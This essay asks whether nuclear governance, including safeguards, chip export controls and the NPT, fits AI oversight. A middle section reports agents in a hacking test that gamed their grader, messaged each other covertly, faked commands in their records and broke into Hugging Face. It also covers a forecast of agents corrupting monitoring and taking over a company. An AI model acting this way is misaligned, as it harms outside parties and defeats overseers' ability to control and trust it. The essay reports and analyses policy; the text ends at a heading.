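The federal nuclear monopoly of 1946 has no counterpart in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Vermeer doubts that any attempt to monopolise frontier AI would be realistic.

This rules out copying the 1946 act, but it does not make federal oversight unnecessary. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each makes decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Polls show that most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Voters can at least remove a president, but not the head of an AI company.

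In 1946 the government could learn about the newest bomb design by asking its own laboratories. Advanced AI is privately owned, so the government now has to find out from companies what they have built. A duty to report dangerous abilities is therefore a more natural starting point than a licence. It would also take less freedom from companies that have never needed permission to build.

### Devices that wait and systems that act

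A warhead does nothing until someone arms and launches it. Nuclear security therefore focuses on people: thieves, spies, careless operators and officials who might act without orders. The United States even shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wants an equivalent for AI that rivals would want each other to use.

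A lock of that kind guards against unauthorised users, but an AI agent carrying out an authorised task can take steps that nobody approved. Nuclear rules do not have to account for this, because plutonium cannot act. If agents can do serious damage on their own, the case for some outside check is stronger, but rules designed to keep people away from dangerous objects are a less useful model for it.

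### Agreement about the danger

The bombing of Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb does to a city. Vermeer thinks that the atomic bombings, pictures of later hydrogen bomb tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl created a level of public fear that AI might never cause. *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary published by Digital Watch, says one of the main differences between the fields is that AI has no established path to global destruction.

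A technology can be dangerous even without agreement that it is. Physicists had good reason to fear the bomb before 1945, while it existed only in theory. But a lack of agreement affects how much power voters should be willing to give officials, and a conservative who wants evidence before accepting a new regulator is not being unreasonable.

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its two investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

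OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each task requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break in the specified way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all got software from the same store, and some found that they could leave messages there by creating folders.

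About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents turned to Hugging Face to search for clues about the grader. On 10 July one found working login details exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

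Some agents also tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI did not discover the attack until 19 July, after other agents had gained control of one of its computing clusters, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

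### What the break-in is evidence of

The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale and attack an outside company without being told to do either. It also shows that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents and take more than a week to notice. These facts rebut the sceptics' claim that loss of control happens only in science fiction.

This evidence does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and their assigned work was hacking, with OpenAI's usual safeguards against it switched off for the test. METR's agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Its investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part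 in the attack.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they might then corrupt the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take control of its work. This is a more concrete path to catastrophe than critics of the analogy had to consider in 2023, but everything after the hidden operation is still a forecast.

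One reader of her essay wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description of a system that was just trying very hard to finish its task. The reader may well be right, and the distinction matters for how engineers should fix the problem. It matters less to Hugging Face, because its servers were no safer with intruders who were after a grade than with intruders who had some other aim.

The closest nuclear parallel to the July 2026 incident is probably Three Mile Island, where safety systems and operators failed but the public escaped serious injury. An accident like that justifies inspecting how a company runs its operations, but it is not enough to estimate the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The July incident makes an estimate of one in a million harder to defend, though nobody can derive one in a thousand from it.

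It also has not produced the kind of agreement that followed Hiroshima. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that analysts believed the agents' coordination significantly raised the risk of AI escaping human control. In September, according to Gioino, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Experts now have a common set of facts, which they lacked a year ago, but they still disagree about what those facts imply.

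The break-in bears on which rule to choose because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The pre-release approval that Trump's allies requested would not have applied to that model. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need authority over what companies do with models during training and testing, which would intrude more on private business than checking a finished product.

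### What an imperfect analogy can do

Hatz defends the analogy without claiming that the technologies are closely alike. Her review, written in August 2025, covers 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI governance. She searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language work and added others from the reference lists of those she had chosen. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. The selected works address four problems: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

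One researcher found that writers use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require a close match. First, they borrow its terms. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rivals will not race for dominance if each can sabotage the other's AI projects. Second, they draw warnings from nuclear history. Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that secrecy would not keep a leading AI project far ahead of its rivals, so nobody should postpone safety work until the last moment. Third, they use the comparison to widen the options that people will discuss, because governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy, even though the Baruch Plan failed.

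This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but its evidence is limited because Hatz selected works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. A writer who found the comparison useless and wrote about aviation instead would not be among the 43. The review therefore shows how people who use the analogy benefit from it, but it cannot show that they chose better than people who studied other cases.

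*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy fits perfectly, but prefers nuclear arms control partly because AI researchers already share its ideas about deterrence. A familiar vocabulary saves time, but it can also carry unchecked assumptions, such as the assumption that AI is mainly a weapon.

### The likeness a politician needs

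Gioino reported in November 2026 that Senator Hickenlooper made the argument by saying, "We regulate nuclear weapons," and adding that regulations also apply before an airplane can go into service. Hatz's defence does not cover this use. The senator was arguing that the country should regulate AI because it regulates these other technologies, and that inference depends on AI being similar to them.

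For the nuclear model to apply, AI must share the properties that justify an exception to limited government for nuclear weapons. It can differ in every other way, including whether a government laboratory invented it. An AI-designed pathogen would meet this test, but most everyday uses of AI would not.

Hickenlooper's comparison to airplanes is a much weaker form of the argument. Bombs and airliners have little in common except that both are dangerous and the government regulates both. Few people hold the view that the two examples together refute, which is that the government should never regulate a technology. A Republican sceptic still has to explain why AI belongs with the bomb rather than with ordinary products.

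Vermeer argues that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious and widespread risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor, while AI that poses minimal risks may suit the lighter arrangements that grew up around the internet. Makrehchi draws similar distinctions, comparing AI's worst risks with nuclear technology, its economic effects with the Industrial Revolution and its spread with earlier waves of computing. He thinks ordinary standards, audits and liability are enough for most applications, but extreme ones call for measures such as capability thresholds and independent audits. He also warns that AI spreads so quickly that treaty-like methods may be too slow.

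Conservatives who compare AI to the bomb may want only a small inspectorate, but the comparison can also be used to justify a vast federal project. Gibbons notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original was one of the largest government projects in American history. It was secret, employed well over 100,000 people and spent about $2 billion, most of it before Congress as a whole knew what it was for.

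## Controlling materials: uranium and plutonium compared with chips and model weights

The fourth premise of the argument is that nuclear-style controls would work on AI without restricting liberty too much. The most promising of these controls is the control of materials, which is the technical core of nonproliferation. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are hard to make and can easily be weighed, so inspectors who can account for all of them don't have to guess anyone's intentions. The method also leaves alone almost everyone who doesn't handle the materials. Supporters of AI oversight hope to do something similar with the chips used to train frontier models.

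### How inspectors account for plutonium and uranium

A country that accepts full safeguards starts by declaring all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme, its location, and the layout of each plant that handles it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to confirm that the plant matches the drawings. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures whatever enters or leaves each one, and periodically counts and weighs what is there. The inspectors then check a balance:

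*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the count is 507 kg, 3 kg is missing.

A plant's material balance is rarely zero, even when nothing has been diverted, because material sticks to pipes and instruments make errors. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary therefore treats the balance as a statistical test. Inspectors usually accept a false alarm rate of 5% or less. They plan their sampling to give a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high assurance, and a 20% chance where they accept low assurance.

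They also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The method is harder to apply at large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

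Inspectors therefore put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. A missing or damaged seal counts as an anomaly. Seals and cameras help against tricks that a simple count would miss, such as replacing a fuel assembly with a dummy or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

The timing of visits depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts. The standard goal is to detect a sudden diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency estimates that making the parts would take seven to ten days from plutonium metal and one to three months from spent fuel. So even if inspectors met the one-month goal, someone who stole plutonium metal could finish the parts before the theft was detected.

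The significant quantity is partly a budget decision. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an older argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that the IAEA's figures should be about one-eighth as large.

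This accounting covers only material that a country has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the original safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, though in each case the country gave up its weapons programme or others discovered the programme before it produced a bomb. After inspectors failed to notice how close Iraq had come to building a bomb, governments agreed in the 1990s to stronger safeguards, with wider declarations and easier access to suspicious sites. Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger safeguards. That is a good record, although it would not include undiscovered violations.

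### Chips in place of centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the fullest early statement of the comparison. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate, which centrifuges enrich to fuel or bomb grade. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which turn data into models of varying ability. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

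Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. The dual-use items that nuclear exporters watch each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. A government with influence over that company can therefore affect the whole supply of advanced chips.

| Nuclear safeguard | Possible AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
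| Declared stocks | Register of advanced chips and data centres | Smuggled chips give off no radiation |
| Material balance | Declared training runs compared with the work a site could have done | Chips stay in place after a secret run |
| Seals and cameras | Secure chips, taps on network cables, power meters | Most of the technology is unproven |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres, interviews with staff | Visits may expose trade secrets |
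| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Better training methods make it out of date |

A customs officer with a radiation detector has some chance of finding plutonium in a shipping container, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other electronics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, because a search for rogue data centres looks unlikely to succeed.

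The material balance is harder to copy than the register. Diverted plutonium is missing from the store, but a chip can be used for a secret training run without leaving its rack. Counting chips would not reveal that run, so the accounts have to cover the work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to estimate a data centre's total computing work, check that the declared jobs add up to it, and rerun parts of those jobs to see whether the declarations were accurate.

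Inspectors would face the same measurement problem at a large computing site as at a large plutonium plant. If a site could perform 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and inspectors could estimate its work only to within 10%, its operator might hide 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

In their 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues draw on interviews with 18 experts to propose six separate layers of checks. Three are technical: chips that keep a secure log of their activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and the power sensors. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think the layers involving people could give some assurance with little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. They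 also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power.

In a 2023 paper, Baker's rough calculations suggested that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less, if someone first developed secure ways of checking a chip without exposing its owner's data. He also noted that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors, for example, started with only research reactors. A conservative may find that history less reassuring than Baker does, because it also shows officials steadily gaining wider access.

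Even perfect accounts of chips and model weights would omit the most important fact, which is whether a model will do harm. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. AI has no such measurement for harm. An inspector who confirms that a developer used 10^26 FLOP knows the size of the training run but still needs to test the model.

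### A significant quantity that shrinks

A compute threshold is the closest thing AI has to a significant quantity. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a large training run gets from Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order and in the proposed ATOMIC Act, then needs

*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.*

A developer who wants to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips, while one who takes a year needs about 7,900. Either number of chips would be hard to hide, and few companies would have to report.

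But these numbers fall as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The next table applies those rates to the 100-day run to show how many of the same chips a developer would need to match the original model.

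| Time since the original run | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 16,000 | 10,200 | 5,500 |
| 2 years | 8,800 | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| 4 years | 2,700 | 450 | 40 |

Faster chips would lower all these numbers further. The data behind the estimate stop in 2023, so the present rate may differ, and the wide range makes any four-year forecast very rough. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but that figure measures the price of getting answers from a model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to the compute used in training.

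The mass of material needed for a bomb cannot keep shrinking in this way. Weapon designers did learn to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. Estimates of the amount needed by the IAEA and its severest critics differ by only a factor of eight. At the middle rate in the table, the compute needed to train an AI model to a given capability falls by that much in two years.

A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering models as capable as the first one it covered, the regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^24 after four years. The rule would then cover firms with a few hundred chips, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow exception to limited government. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects.

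The alternative is to leave the threshold high and oversee only the newest models, which would let older abilities spread unregulated. Sastry and colleagues more or less accept this, suggesting that compute rules may affect when a dangerous ability becomes widely available and to whom, but not whether it does. On that view, a threshold delays the spread, and the delay helps only if people use it to vaccinate, patch software and guard laboratories. Nuclear safeguards aim to do more than delay, since 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in forty years as it is today.

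### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States already restricts AI hardware through export licences, but an American company can install any number of chips at home without the Commerce Department's permission. Export controls are probably the easiest part of the nuclear model for a limited-government conservative to accept, because the Constitution plainly gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the rules mostly affect foreign buyers.

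The rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, described in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) trained on more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which was never enforced.

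A year after the Diffusion Rule, the government loosened its chip controls on China but kept Nvidia's best chips off limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The bureau requires buyers to screen their own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Newsday reported that China may not use the chips for military purposes and may import no more than half as many as American customers buy.

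Then in November 2026 the government tightened chip export controls elsewhere. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which controls on physical shipments did not stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must find out who owns and controls their customers. The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote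 Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would buy 300,000 chips. If a tenth of them, or 30,000, had reached a single buyer in China, that buyer would have had enough for the 100-day run in the example. No one has established that this happened, but nuclear inspectors would consider it a disaster if they could not tell whether ten significant quantities of nuclear material were missing.

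Chip controls are also enforced much more gently than nuclear controls, under which no regulator would leave unlicensed plutonium where it was. In May 2026 the government confirmed that Chinese-owned firms outside China still needed licences for advanced chips. But data centres that had received chips without the proper licence did not have to stop using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

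Some Republicans want stricter controls. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reported that the House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where their buyers said they would be, which would be a first step towards a register.

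These controls also show the kind of discretion Hayek warned about. The government issued the November rule without the usual public notice and comment. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have put off acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press. A chip company cannot plan around rules that depend on the state of a trade truce. Sastry and colleagues observe that the controls also give other countries a reason to build a chip industry that does not need American parts. Better verification might help with both problems. Baker and colleagues argue that if an exporter could prove what its customers were doing with the chips, Washington could replace some bans on whole countries with rules about use, and American companies could sell more.

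### Copies, open weights and distillation

When someone steals plutonium, the inventory comes up short, but someone who copies model weights leaves the original untouched. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the copy takes far less computing than training the original did.

The release of model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation, which Sastry and colleagues count among the significant limits of the comparison. Information about bomb design has spread widely without producing many bombs, because a builder still needs the material. Weights are also information, but they contain the result of training, which is the expensive step. Publishing them is more like handing out enriched uranium than publishing a blueprint, except that weights can be copied without limit.

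Some developers publish their weights on purpose, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Open-weight models let a small firm or a university work without depending on a large AI company, which ought to appeal to anyone who worries about concentrated power. They also let people inspect the model. But a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. A register of chips would have recorded the original training run but nothing done with the weights afterwards.

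A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with its own model, using about 800,000 examples to improve six smaller models.

The cost is tiny by the standards of a compute threshold. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Training a model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of answers would take

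*6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP,*

or about a day and a half on eight of the chips in the earlier example. A threshold of 10^26 is more than 200,000 times higher. The student model must already be fairly good, and it usually remains weaker than its teacher, so distillation doesn't make large training runs unnecessary. It does mean that selling access to a model can spread part of its ability, whereas nobody can extract plutonium from the electricity that a reactor sells.

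A company can limit distillation by watching for customers who send suspiciously many questions, and it can protect weights with better security. It has commercial reasons to do both, so a federal duty to guard the weights of the most capable models against theft would be one of the less intrusive forms of oversight. The duty has a close nuclear precedent, since the government requires guards and locks for fissile material. It would not affect models that their owners choose to give away.

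### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate energy as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it.

The main test came in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was hiding the weapons programme from voters. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court to block publication.

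Judge Robert Warren granted the order. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country develop the weapon faster. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, while a later court could repair a wrongful restriction on free speech. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case. The magazine published the article, and no appeals court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

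Warren's reasoning would be easy to apply to AI, because almost any restraint on publication looks minor next to a large enough possible harm. Believers in limited government should be uneasy about an argument that works equally well for any prediction that is frightening enough. The outcome was more encouraging, because although the secret came out, there is no sign that anyone built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Controls on nuclear material still worked after the government failed to keep the information secret.

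### Encryption as the closer precedent

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. By the 1990s banks and other businesses needed it too, and anyone could copy it across a border in seconds. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption programs but refused a licence for a disk containing the same programs.

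Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one in 1999. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech. It also objected to the licensing scheme because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court.

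The ruling is famous but weak as precedent, because the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the rehearing. Another appeals court did hold that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. The economic argument was probably at least as important as the legal one. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American firms business without keeping the technology from anyone.

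In practice, model weights are more like encryption software than plutonium. Both are files that people can copy for free, both have far more lawful uses than harmful ones, and foreigners can make both. The Diffusion Rule already reflected this, since it covered only unpublished weights.

The legal resemblance is less exact. Bernstein's code expressed his ideas to other mathematicians, but nobody reads a trillion weights to learn what their author thinks, and the panel was careful not to say that all software is speech. A court might treat weights as more like a machine, which the government may regulate for what it does. Or it might decide that publishing weights is a way for researchers to communicate, since others study and build on them. The dangers also differ, because encryption mainly protects its user, though it also protects criminals, while a model that can plan a biological attack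 helps someone hurt other people.

The choice of precedent matters most for research papers. A compute threshold becomes less useful over time because researchers keep discovering and publishing better ways to train models. To keep 10^26 FLOP as stable a threshold as 8 kg of plutonium, the government would have to keep those discoveries secret by extending something like the "born secret" rule to ordinary computer science. It could do that for nuclear physics in 1946 because it controlled nearly the whole field. Applied to AI, the same rule would cover students' notebooks and conference talks, a much greater intrusion on liberty than any register of chips. Someone who accepts federal oversight of AI but distrusts federal control of speech therefore has good reason to adopt the nuclear model's export controls and physical security but reject its restricted data rule.

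Open weights are the hardest case for material controls. Congress could forbid companies to publish a model that fails a specific test, such as one that checks whether it gives substantial help in making a pathogen. The law would meet most of the panel's objections in Bernstein's case if it required the test to be announced in advance, set a short deadline for officials and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. But it would not bind a foreign developer who published an equally capable model the following month.

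## Agreements between rival states: the nonproliferation treaty as a model

Congress cannot bind Chinese developers, so an American rule about frontier models would leave part of the danger untouched unless Beijing adopted a similar one. People who want an agreement with China often cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it is good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated mainly to keep the bomb from other countries, which is easier to agree on than limits on themselves.

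### What the members promised

Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

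In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. All members also promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The bargain is uneven because inspectors check the promise not to build weapons, but nobody inspects compliance with the promise to negotiate, which has no deadline. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

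The NPT set no limit on American or Soviet arsenals. The superpowers limited them through separate agreements, starting in 1972. A politician who wants the United States and China to restrain each other therefore needs a precedent more like the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other. According to Hatz, a 2024 study by Hickey concluded from that treaty that inspectors have to be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Engineers can estimate a missile's range from its size, but a dangerous AI model looks the same from the outside as a harmless one.

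### The record since 1970

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. The treaty has about 190 members, and the exact number depends on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Four countries never joined: India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons (though Israel does not confirm it), and South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme.

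North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it refused them access to two suspicious sites, and the agency reported it to the United Nations Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide any control regime into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. In North Korea, enforcement failed even though verification had worked.

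Iran, a treaty member since 1970, secretly built an enrichment plant, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. In 2015 it agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, all of it below 4%, in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By June 2025, the agency estimated, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That stock would contain up to 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month and attacked the country again in 2026. Governments had unusually exact information about the problem from inspectors, but the treaty provided no peaceful way to solve it.

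### Treaty, alliances or export controls

Counting the members that never built a bomb exaggerates the treaty's effect, because most of them never wanted one and gave up little by signing. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this statistically and still finds that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. Other scholars give more of the credit to American power. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes the treaty as one tool among several, including alliances, sanctions and threats. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that fear of American sanctions kept countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes.

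Individual cases mostly support the wider explanation:

| Country | What it did | What seems to have decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Joined in 1975 while secretly pursuing a bomb | American threats to weaken the alliance |
| Iraq | Ran a secret programme as a member | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then inspections |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 | Its own decision as the Cold War and apartheid ended |
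| Ukraine | Returned Soviet warheads to Russia and joined in 1994 | Money, pressure and security assurances, which Russia later broke |
| Libya | Ran a secret programme as a member | Sanctions and a 2003 deal with Washington and London |

Export controls also helped slow the spread of the bomb. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told the House committee on China in June 2025 that they did so because they covered a well-defined set of technologies and know-how that few people held (U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He warned that export controls alone would not be enough for AI.

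Nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the treaty, because these tools worked together. Inspectors supplied evidence, while alliances and trade gave Washington leverage. Washington could use the same leverage on countries that want American chips or protection. It has much less over China, which doesn't rely on the United States for defence and relies on it less and less for chips.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

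In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. It grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which advisers to the State Department had written a few months earlier. Under his plan, an international authority would control the world's dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and license the harmless ones. Baruch added to the report's proposals that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

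The order of the steps was a serious problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons, which it would dispose of only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and settling the controls later. Either way, the side that moved first would have to trust the other to finish. That December a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

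Hatz summarises two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On their account, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both would gain by keeping the bomb from anyone else. Better diplomacy could have fixed some of the problems Zaidi and Dafoe identify, but if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, it would not have been enough while only one side had the bomb.

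### The same lessons for Washington and Beijing

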